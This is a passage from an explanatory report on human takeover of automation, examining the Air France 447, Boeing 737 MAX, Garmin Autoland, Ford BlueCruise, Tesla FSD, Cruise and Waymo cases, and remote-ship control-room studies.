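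The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", while the BEA's list of causes includes several actions by the crew. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, while prosecutors had to prove negligence and show that it caused the deaths. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that prosecutors concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents. The conviction therefore provides little evidence about whether a better display would have saved the aircraft.

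### Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On Air France 447, the automation disconnected and the crew had to fly manually, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX an automated function kept operating on false data and counteracted the crew's control inputs.

The software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), was added because the aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up at steep angles of attack. When pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS could lower the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, an adjustment called trim. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still read high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

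If a pilot only partly reversed each MCAS movement, unwanted trim would build up. Suppose MCAS adds 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot removes 2. After five activations, 2.5 degrees of unwanted trim remain, as much as after one uncorrected activation.

On 29 October 2018, after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, the captain countered nose-down trim from MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who applied less nose-up trim each time, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had never heard of it.

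After that accident, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 tried to follow this advice, using two switches to cut off electric trim. This stopped MCAS and put trimming into a reversionary state, in which the crew could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. Electric trim came back on, MCAS lowered the nose again and the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

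In both cases, the bad sensor also set off alerts not directly related to trim. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes the Ethiopian crew as facing a barrage of alarms while the automation repeatedly forced the nose down. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not.

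### The response that Boeing assumed

According to the magazine Flying, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar failure with a standard remedy, and so gave them no specific training for it. The assumption was not absurd, but classic runaway trim is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped after each burst and whenever the pilot trimmed against it. This made it look as if the pilot had solved the problem.

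The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would. It had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the pilots didn't also have to deal with a shaking control column or conflicting airspeed readings.

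Boeing tested the design with users in what it took to be the relevant emergency, but the test reproduced only one of the fault's several symptoms. In terms of the takeover condition, it measured how long pilots need to understand a trim problem when nothing else is wrong. This matters for the claim about human-centred design because it shows that a team can carry out the fourth activity in the ISO standard, evaluation with users, and still get a dangerously wrong answer.

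The FAA's rules did little to prevent this. As AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports, the agency allowed manufacturers to assume how pilots would respond, without clear guidance on the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations, which come down to three requests:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking account of every alert that a fault could trigger, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The FAA should require the same for other airliners and notify foreign regulators.
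- The FAA should develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, with help from human factors experts, and require manufacturers to use them.
- The FAA should set design standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots see which failure matters most, and then require such tools in airliners.

In the NTSB's announcement, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report is therefore good evidence that Boeing's assumption failed twice, but it does not show how often the assumption would have held.

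### The redesign and its tests

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second accident, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with changes to the software, displays and training.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS uses one | MCAS compares two, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
| Repetition | Activates again and again while the reading stays high | Activates once for each high-angle event |
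| Strength | Repeated activations can overpower the pilot's pull on the control column | The pilot can always counter it with the control column |
| Alert for disagreeing sensors | Works only with an optional display | Standard |
| Training for existing 737 pilots | A short computer course that didn't mention MCAS | Includes simulator sessions with MCAS and trim faults |

Boeing argued that pilots didn't need simulator training until January 2020, when it changed its position after simulator tests in which many airline pilots reportedly relied on their flying skills instead of following the correct emergency procedures. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had airline crews with varying experience try the proposed procedures and training in a simulator near London. This was closer to a human-centred process than the original tests, because the pilots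 faced false sensor readings and the accompanying alerts, and their performance could still change what the regulators required.

A trim fault could hardly have surprised the crews in the evaluation, because any pilot invited to assess a 737 MAX in 2020 knew what to look for. The evaluation also didn't compare the old and new designs with similar crews, which would have shown how much the redesign improved people's ability to take control.

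Most of the protection probably comes from pilots needing to take control less often. MCAS now switches itself off when one sensor is bad, and the pilot can still fly the aircraft after a single activation. The improved insulin pump also did better mainly because it handed control to the user less often.

### An aircraft that took over from its pilots

Garmin's Autoland, by contrast, is an emergency system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there, sends radio messages to air traffic control and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it also starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems incapacitated. Without oxygen at high altitude, a pilot may be able to act for only a few minutes.

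Garmin says Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, in King Air Magazine, quotes statements from Garmin and the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, the emergency systems engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes in full Garmin's statement confirming the date, place and successful landing.

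The pilots were conscious throughout and could have switched the system off. They left it on and monitored it because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator says they were ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned. The system was a planned fallback that they chose to keep using, and they had a reason to watch it closely, unlike a driver forty minutes into a monotonous motorway journey.

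The operator also gave the system's "all-or-nothing" design as a reason for leaving it on. The pilots could not keep the automatic flying while choosing the airport or handling communications themselves. Woods and Sarter had objected to such arrangements, but the restriction did no apparent harm here, perhaps because the system chose a good airport.

The aircraft's automatic radio messages wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* repeated the error before AVweb issued an update. The message was a reasonable default, since controllers should clear the way for an aircraft whose pilots may be unconscious. But the automation had no reliable information about the pilots' condition, whereas in the usual mode awareness problem the pilots lack information about the automation. Controllers who believe nobody is flying won't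 expect a pilot to change course.

One landing shows that the sequence can work in a real emergency, but not how often it will. The account of that landing also comes largely from companies with an interest in a good result. A useful record would cover every activation on the more than 1,700 aircraft that have the system, including any that pilots cancelled.

### Whether training and maintenance mattered more

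Many people in aviation would say that these accidents had more to do with training and maintenance than with interfaces. Flying's *The Final Chapter*, discussing the BEA's findings on Air France 447, describes almost all the events that led to the crash as matters of crew training and expectations. The case is quite strong. Pilots learn in their first hours of flying to lower the nose in a stall, and newer probes might have prevented the whole sequence.

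Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air accident. A repair shop had miscalibrated the faulty sensor, and the mechanics who fitted it didn't catch the error. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault, but their written report left out the shaking control column and their use of the cut-off switches. The next crew therefore took off with the fault uncorrected and without knowing that the switches had worked the night before.

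Training has limits, though. All three Air France pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. The central display showed no messages in that exercise but a string of them in the accident. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why the crew didn't make the connection, and it says pilots can't be trained for every form the fault can take. Practice hadn't helped the pilots in the NASA skill tests deal with instrument faults either.

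The BEA also treats training and display design as partial substitutes. Training has to compensate when a display can't lead a competent crew to the right diagnosis. Working probes and correctly calibrated sensors are better than either because they prevent the transition. Maintenance therefore looks like the surest remedy for the faults in these accidents, while interface design matters more for faults that nobody has anticipated or fixed, since even a crew with excellent training needs some help with those.

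This complicates the claim in Earthy and Downs's list more than it refutes it. A human-centred team can ask for training as well as displays, but it usually can't control how well a repair shop calibrates a sensor five years later.

### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports are best at explaining how events happened and in what order. The BEA could show that the stall warning stopped because of the 60-knot rule, which averaged simulator results would not have revealed. Investigators can also identify information the crew lacked, such as a message about unreliable speeds.

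Even with recorders, investigators have to guess at some of what the crew saw. The A330 didn't record the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying, and the BEA could only partly reconstruct it. It also couldn't tell what the weather radar had shown, or whether anyone had cleared messages from the central display.

Selection is a larger problem, because accident reports leave out the faults that crews handled safely. Suppose there were 10 accidents with one warning design and 5 with another, but crews faced 100,000 faults with the first and only 10,000 with the second. The first design would have had one accident per 10,000 faults and the second one per 2,000. Someone who read only the accident reports would prefer the second design, although its accident rate was five times as high.

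The pilots of the previous Lion Air flight had the same aircraft, sensor fault and repeated nose-down trim, and an off-duty pilot was with them in the cockpit. They cut off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. Successful recoveries easily escape attention, and few people outside the airline would have heard of this one if the aircraft hadn't crashed the next morning. The flight shows that a crew could recover from the fault, but two flights are too few to show whether most crews would, or how much the third pilot helped.

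Hindsight makes the right action look more obvious than it was. A reader of the Air France report knows from the first page that the aircraft is stalling, so finds the crew's behaviour baffling, but the pilots had to work that out from conflicting signals at night. Asking what another crew would have done is a sensible safeguard, particularly when investigators can check the answer against similar flights, as the BEA did.

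Experts can also disagree about the same recordings. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for making flight 302 unrecoverable. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Both claims depend on what would have happened if the software or the crew had behaved differently. To test them, researchers would have to put many unsuspecting crews through the same failure in a simulator, with the original design and with an alternative, and count how many kept control. Most airline pilots would now guess the cause of repeated nose-down trim on a 737 MAX, so the comparison would be most informative for faults that haven't yet caused a famous accident.

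## Crash investigations and field records: driver assistance and driverless taxis

Road crashes are far more common than airliner accidents, but investigators usually know less about each one. Cars carry no voice recorder, and US rules don't require them to record what their automation was doing. A few crashes have been fully investigated, and regulators' files and studies of everyday driving provide some information about the rest.

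In an early case, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking and relied on an employee in the driving seat to deal with emergencies, but the employee was looking at her phone. The NTSB blamed her failure to watch the road, as well as Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers and its lack of measures against complacency.

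### What Ford learned from its users

BlueCruise, Ford's version of the motorway assistance described earlier, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, but they must keep watching the road. The Wall Street Journal's account of Ford's preparations for it, based on unredacted company documents, is a rare public record of a carmaker testing takeovers with users before launch.

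In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, the rival system from General Motors. Eighty percent of them missed the first flashing green light that signalled them to take the wheel, though they noticed later warnings. One in four wrongly believed the car would steer itself back if it drifted out of its lane. Participants also worried they would become "too complacent or lazy" with the system on.

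In 2019, Ford tested a system it was developing in California. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct cruise-control button, and 60% had the same mistaken belief about drifting. When Ford simulated an event that required a takeover, 10% did not respond to the first prompts. The two tests used different cars and different events, so the gap between this 10% and GM's 80% doesn't show that Ford's warnings were better.

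Ford says it then refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts, and that nearly all participants in tests before the launch understood the critical features after one drive. According to Axios' *Ford, GM, Mercedes beat Tesla on driver assistance tech* (2023), the magazine Consumer Reports ranked BlueCruise first among 12 carmakers' systems, partly because drivers could steer alongside the automation without switching it off.

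Ford practised human-centred design when it watched people use a prototype, found what confused them and changed it. But the tests mostly measured whether newcomers understood the system, while the participants worried about what they would do once they were used to it, which a single drive can't test.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The fullest account is NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

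| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact (limit) | 74.7 mph (70) | 72.4 mph (45, in a work zone) |
| Clear line of sight | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, less if traffic blocked the view |
| Attention alerts in the last 30 seconds | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly on the navigation screen | Towards the windscreen, probably at a phone |
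| System's assessment of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

Neither car issued a takeover request, because nothing in BlueCruise had failed. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had previously detected it moving. At long range, sensors can misidentify a bridge or a sign as a stopped car, and braking hard when nothing is in the way is dangerous. The owner's manual included general warnings about the cruise control's limits but did not mention this one.

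Automatic emergency braking remained on as a separate safeguard, but it acted only at the highest of six levels of confidence that an obstacle was real. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level of confidence. The car went from the normal state to an emergency with no transition that the driver could have recognised.

In San Antonio, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-on mode earlier in the journey and prompted the driver to hold the wheel. He did so within two seconds both times, but minutes later he needed to act without a prompt.

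Both drivers may have had time to stop. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier motorway example, the San Antonio driver could have stopped if he had braked within about 9.5 seconds of the Honda coming into view. He would have needed some of that time to realise that the Honda wasn't moving, which is hard to judge at night from far away. In Philadelphia, the driver had about 2.8 seconds to start braking at the speed the car was doing, and would have had 6.5 at the speed limit. A car ahead had swerved round the stopped vehicles just before the crash and may have hidden them until later than this assumes, leaving even less time.

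That makes limiting speed the most effective design change in the Philadelphia case. Ford's speed assistance could read speed limit signs, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers who used it could set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. Restricting hands-free driving to the speed limit would have more than doubled the time budget without any new display. It might not have saved anyone, because the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit.

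### What the camera counted as attention

BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the system gives a visual alert, sometimes with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, it gives further alerts and eventually brakes the car. But looking back at the road for only 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without ever triggering an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car covers about 160 metres between those glances. The San Antonio driver came fairly close to this pattern. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked ahead for a total of either 0.4 seconds or about one second (the NTSB gives both figures), and the system classified him as attentive.

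In Philadelphia, the driver appears to have held her phone above the steering wheel, in line with the road, so the camera system wrongly classified her as looking ahead.

Ford told the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that both drivers had ignored warnings for about 30 seconds. The alert records don't support this. The Philadelphia driver got one alert, and the system recorded her eyes on the road three seconds later. Both San Antonio alerts were the type that starts a sequence, which suggests that the driver looked up after the first and then looked away again. Each driver met the monitor's requirement and then became distracted again, which the monitor's design allowed.

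The NTSB said the main causes were the drivers' distraction and overreliance on the automation, along with alcohol in Philadelphia. It also found that the system's inability to detect the stationary Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford's poor integration of speed control contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that the design of its cruise control had not contributed to either crash.

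The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitor add up short distractions, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alert drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. These changes address what went wrong quite directly, but the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it show that keeping drivers' eyes on the road won't prevent every crash. Better monitoring would probably have helped most in San Antonio, where the driver had time to see the Honda but wasn't looking.

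The San Antonio crash also counts against the view that confusion is the main problem. The driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in the car, and the NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. He would probably have passed Ford's tests, which checked whether people understood the system.

### Tesla and reduced visibility

BlueCruise was working as designed when it failed to respond. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a possible silent failure in the degraded state. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, brakes and navigates on most roads, but the driver must supervise it throughout. Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021, and it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras.

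NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million (NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect is that FSD fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The agency counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto reports that NHTSA is examining six more, and that in several of the crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The news aggregator Briefly quotes a passage saying that, in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

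An alert that arrives just before impact is of no use in the takeover condition, however clear it is. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, breaks the delay into parts. It asks how long passes:

- between the fog or glare coming into view and the system recognising it
- between recognition and the decision to stay engaged or switch off
- between detection and the alert to the driver
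- between the alert and the system switching off.

With those four intervals, NHTSA could work out how much time drivers actually get and compare it with the time people need in experiments. In the letter, NHTSA also asks for any tests Tesla has run of drivers' reaction times.

In 2024 an update turned Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asked why Tesla made this change and whether anyone had tested its effect on drivers. The change conflicts with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, and with the simulator evidence that people respond sooner to a sound.

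There may be a defensible reason to remove the chime. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and the detector catches every such minute but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Drivers would then get about 11 alerts for each one that mattered, and most would soon resent the chime. A team that listened to its users might well remove it, which would improve the normal state at the expense of the degraded one. It would be better to keep the chime for the cases where the system is most certain, if the detector can distinguish them.

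Tesla's publicity could also affect how drivers respond. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla claimed in one post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over when fog appears. Ford has had similar criticism. Fortune (2026) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother at the wheel pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that some systems' names also gave drivers the wrong idea of how attentive they had to be, and that drivers didn't always understand the displays (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

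None of this establishes that Tesla's system is defective, because the letter contains questions, not conclusions. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This suggests that the design can be improved, but that the other six crashes might have happened anyway.

### Drivers who get used to it

Crash investigations can't show whether these drivers were unusual, so researchers have to observe ordinary drivers for weeks to find out. In a field study by the Insurance Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Ford Authority (2024), 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They were more likely to eat or check their phones with the automation on, and this tendency grew as they became comfortable with it. They also quickly learned how to keep the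 system from escalating its warnings.

This supports the worry that short experiments understate complacency. The sample is small, and the volunteers knew they were being recorded, which would normally make people behave better. The study doesn't show that the extra phone use led to crashes, and some drivers may have chosen quiet stretches of road to use their phones.

In a test reported by Ford Authority (2022), monitoring systems with a camera facing the driver alerted inattentive drivers about five times as often as systems that only sensed hands on the wheel. The testers could fool both types, though the cameras were harder to fool. BlueCruise has a camera, so the two fatal crashes are evidence against the rules Ford gave it rather than against cameras in general.

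Insurance Institute researchers reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic braking and similar features. This is disappointing for carmakers, who often present partial automation as a safety feature. But it is also some evidence that complacent drivers are not crashing in large numbers, since insurers' records would probably show it if they were.

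### Crashes that go uncounted

Calculating a crash rate requires a count of crashes and a count of miles driven, and both counts are poor for driver assistance. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford's cars sent it plenty of data, but the data did not include airbag deployments.

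Ford had submitted 35 reports by the end of 2025, and only two listed its cars' data transmissions as the source. Comparisons between manufacturers can be misleading if some learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes and it learns of 90, while another's have 200 and it learns of 40. The first company would report more than twice as many crashes as the second, despite having half as many.

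The mileage figures have the opposite problem, because companies choose when to publish them. Ford says drivers have covered more than half a billion miles with its technology. Two known fatal crashes in hands-free mode over 500 million miles would be 0.4 per 100 million, against a little over one for all driving in the United States. But the 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.05 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Motorways are also safer than other roads, and Ford may not know about every crash. On these figures, BlueCruise could be much safer than ordinary driving or considerably more dangerous.

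To assess Tesla's system in its degraded state, it would be useful to know how many miles are driven with FSD in fog, dust or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't include this figure.

Investigators may not know whether the automation was on. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. A driver has a motive to blame the car. The car's records could show whether the system was on, if they survive. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored what BlueCruise's sensors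 detected had recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power.

A manufacturer that holds the facts may withhold them from the public. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped on a motorway. Tesla's reports to NHTSA show that driver assistance had been engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla redacted the description of events, the software version and whether the system was meant for the road. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that the Dutch authorities' file is also closed to the public.

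Those stops have at least two possible explanations. The cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there, or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the cars may have stopped as they were designed to when a driver is unresponsive. BlueCruise has a similar fallback, which slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it if the driver ignores every alert. Readers of the redacted reports can't tell whether a car malfunctioned or its fallback worked as intended and still left it standing in fast traffic.

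### When stopping adds harm

Driverless taxis depend on stopping even more, because they have no driver to take over. When one can't continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, and people in a control room can advise it or send someone to collect it. How far this reduces the risk depends on how accurately the car perceives its surroundings.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 mph with part of her body underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

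Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to examine the data found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary taxi in traffic may cause another crash, but with a person under the car the only safe action is to stay still. The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something serious had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

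Here the machine was its own fallback, and it failed at the understanding step of the takeover condition. It had enough time, since nothing forced it to move again. A rule to wait for a person's approval after any collision with a pedestrian would not have helped by itself, because the software had not detected that it had hit one in that way. A rule to wait after every collision would have helped, but it would also have blocked more lanes.

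Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put in similar circumstances. It estimated that such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, might otherwise recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No practical programme of user trials would find something that rare, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have between two and twenty such collisions a year. Designers have to find such cases by reasoning about what the software might misinterpret, and then simulate them.

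Field records depend on honest reporting as well as on sensor data, and Cruise failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended the company's permits that month, and Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to NHTSA.

### Remote help when every car needs it

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its remote staff answer questions from the software, such as whether a lane is closed, but they don't steer the cars, which continue to drive themselves. This is close to what Woods and Sarter wanted, since people can redirect the automation without taking over from it completely.

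On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later said that it had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

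Each car was behaving cautiously, and each request was reasonable. The trouble came from many cars entering the same degraded state together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 500 taxis each ask for help once every 25 minutes, about 20 requests arrive each minute and the staff can keep up. Now suppose that in a power cut each taxi asks after every 5 minutes of driving. The staff can still release only 40 taxis a minute, which is enough to keep 200 moving. At any time the other 300 are stopped in the road, and each stop lasts about seven and a half minutes.

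Halving the number of requests would cut the number of stationary taxis from 300 to 100. Doubling the staff would do the same, but the company would have to pay the extra staff on ordinary days too. Waymo's remedy therefore makes sense if the cars can judge a dark junction without the check. If they can't, removing it would reduce congestion but cause collisions. Nobody outside the company has the data to tell whether they can.

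The number of people available to help is a matter of public interest for the same reason. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey opened an inquiry into remote operators after Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. He asked several companies where these workers are, how they are trained and how often cars need them. Much of the public argument was about workers being abroad. Distance can add delay to a video link, but in a power cut the number of workers per car probably matters more. The average response time on a normal day would not reveal a shortage of workers, because a backlog forms only when many cars need help at once.

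### Waymo's crash record

The overall record is good despite these failures. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be a substantial benefit.

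The researchers work for Waymo, so evidence from other sources is useful. Insurance claims provide some, because claimants and insurers have no reason to favour the company. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and property damage claims were 88% lower. Although Waymo took part in this study too, it would find it hard to hide claims from the insurers who pay them.

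Comparing Waymo with human drivers is still difficult. Many minor human crashes never reach the police, while Waymo has to report almost every crash, so researchers must estimate the missing human crashes. Too high an estimate would make Waymo look safer by comparison than it is. This problem is smaller for serious crashes because the police usually attend them. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so they overstate the crash rate of a sober driver in a new car. Waymo drove most of those miles on city streets, so the results provide little evidence about motorways, where a car that stops in its lane is in much more danger of being hit from behind at high speed.

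Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so a fleet as safe as human drivers on average would be expected to have less than one death in the study's 56.7 million miles.

Waymo's cars have few crashes mainly because the automation drives well in the normal state and never relies on a passenger to take over. This is a more basic limitation of the record as evidence for human-centred design. It does support Young and Stanton's cliff-edge principle, although the cars still need remote staff. The crash rate also leaves out most of what went wrong in the power cut. A taxi that blocks a junction for seven minutes without hitting anything is not counted, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it. Regulators who wanted to measure the fallback would need to record every unplanned stop, including its location, length and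 cause, and how long the car waited for an answer.

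## User studies: supervisors of remote ships and of software agents

Operators ashore supervise ships with no crew, and computer users give software agents tasks and leave them running. Their work is similar to that of Waymo's remote staff, who advise taxis that mostly drive themselves. Both groups have to step in when something goes wrong, often after paying attention to something else. Researchers have rarely timed these interventions and have mostly used workshops, interviews, small user studies and usage records, which are good for learning about people's needs, habits and reasons.

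### A control room designed by the ISO method

In *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021) asked whether human-centred design could help operators ashore cope with unexpected events on unmanned ships. Their study is unusually relevant to the claim because they followed ISO 9241-210 and recorded what they did at each stage. They assumed a ship that navigates by itself under continuous supervision. When its software can't solve a problem, the ship enters a fail-safe state until an operator resolves it and returns control to the automation.

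1. *Context of use.* The team held a workshop with six university staff from fields such as cybernetics and interaction design. They also visited air traffic controllers who run airports remotely from Bodø in Norway, and the "safety host" on a self-driving city bus, whom they watched during normal operation and a manual takeover.
2. *Requirements.* These came from the first workshop and a second one with 13 people, whose backgrounds included space control rooms, self-driving cars and marine navigation.
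3. *Design and evaluation.* The team showed the second workshop a 1:20 model of the control room, then made a more detailed model. A full-scale room was under construction when they published.

The team grouped the requirements as technical, physical, organisational and cultural. In the resulting design, one operator supervises one ship, and they believed it could expand to several of each. The operator plans the voyage, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and reviews it afterwards. The operator must be able to work with changing levels of automation and make decisions under time pressure. The team also decided that the room needed a built-in simulator, because training and testing depend on repeatable scenarios.

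The main difficulty was that the users didn't exist yet, so Veitch and colleagues had to infer their needs from similar jobs. The second workshop included only one experienced ship's navigator, who joined remotely, and the team acknowledges that more seafarers would have helped. They did not measure takeovers, so their conclusion that the approach implies safer operation remains untested. The study shows that a team can apply the standard to an autonomous system and trace its decisions back to what it observed.

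Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, studies the same problem with a wider range of methods. Her systematic review identified seven factors that affect decisions: decision support, trust, transparency, teams, task allocation, accountability and situation awareness. She then interviewed people about what they expected, what information they had and what they did. For an environmental survey by an unmanned ship, she broke the operator's work into steps and predicted the errors that the design might cause at each one.

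The interviews led to design and training principles with four aims:

- giving operators accurate expectations of the automation
- supporting them as supervisors
- helping them process digital information
- helping them handle faults and recover the ship.

Lynch argues that designers can use such methods before the users or the system exist. Starting early makes sense because a predicted error costs much less to fix on paper than in a finished control room. But nobody can check how complete the predictions are until operators start work.

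### What operators lose ashore

An officer on a ship's bridge can feel the ship roll, hear the engine and look out of the window, and will notice hull vibration without looking for it. An operator ashore has only the data that sensors collect and the data link carries, so they will learn of the vibration only if a designer thought to measure and display it.

Sound can restore some of the information that operators lose by working remotely. At Bodø, Veitch and colleagues saw controllers turn on sound from the remote airport to hear the aircraft engines. The researchers took this as a sign that sound helps people keep track of a distant situation. That is plausible, but one visit can't show whether the controllers made better decisions with the sound on.

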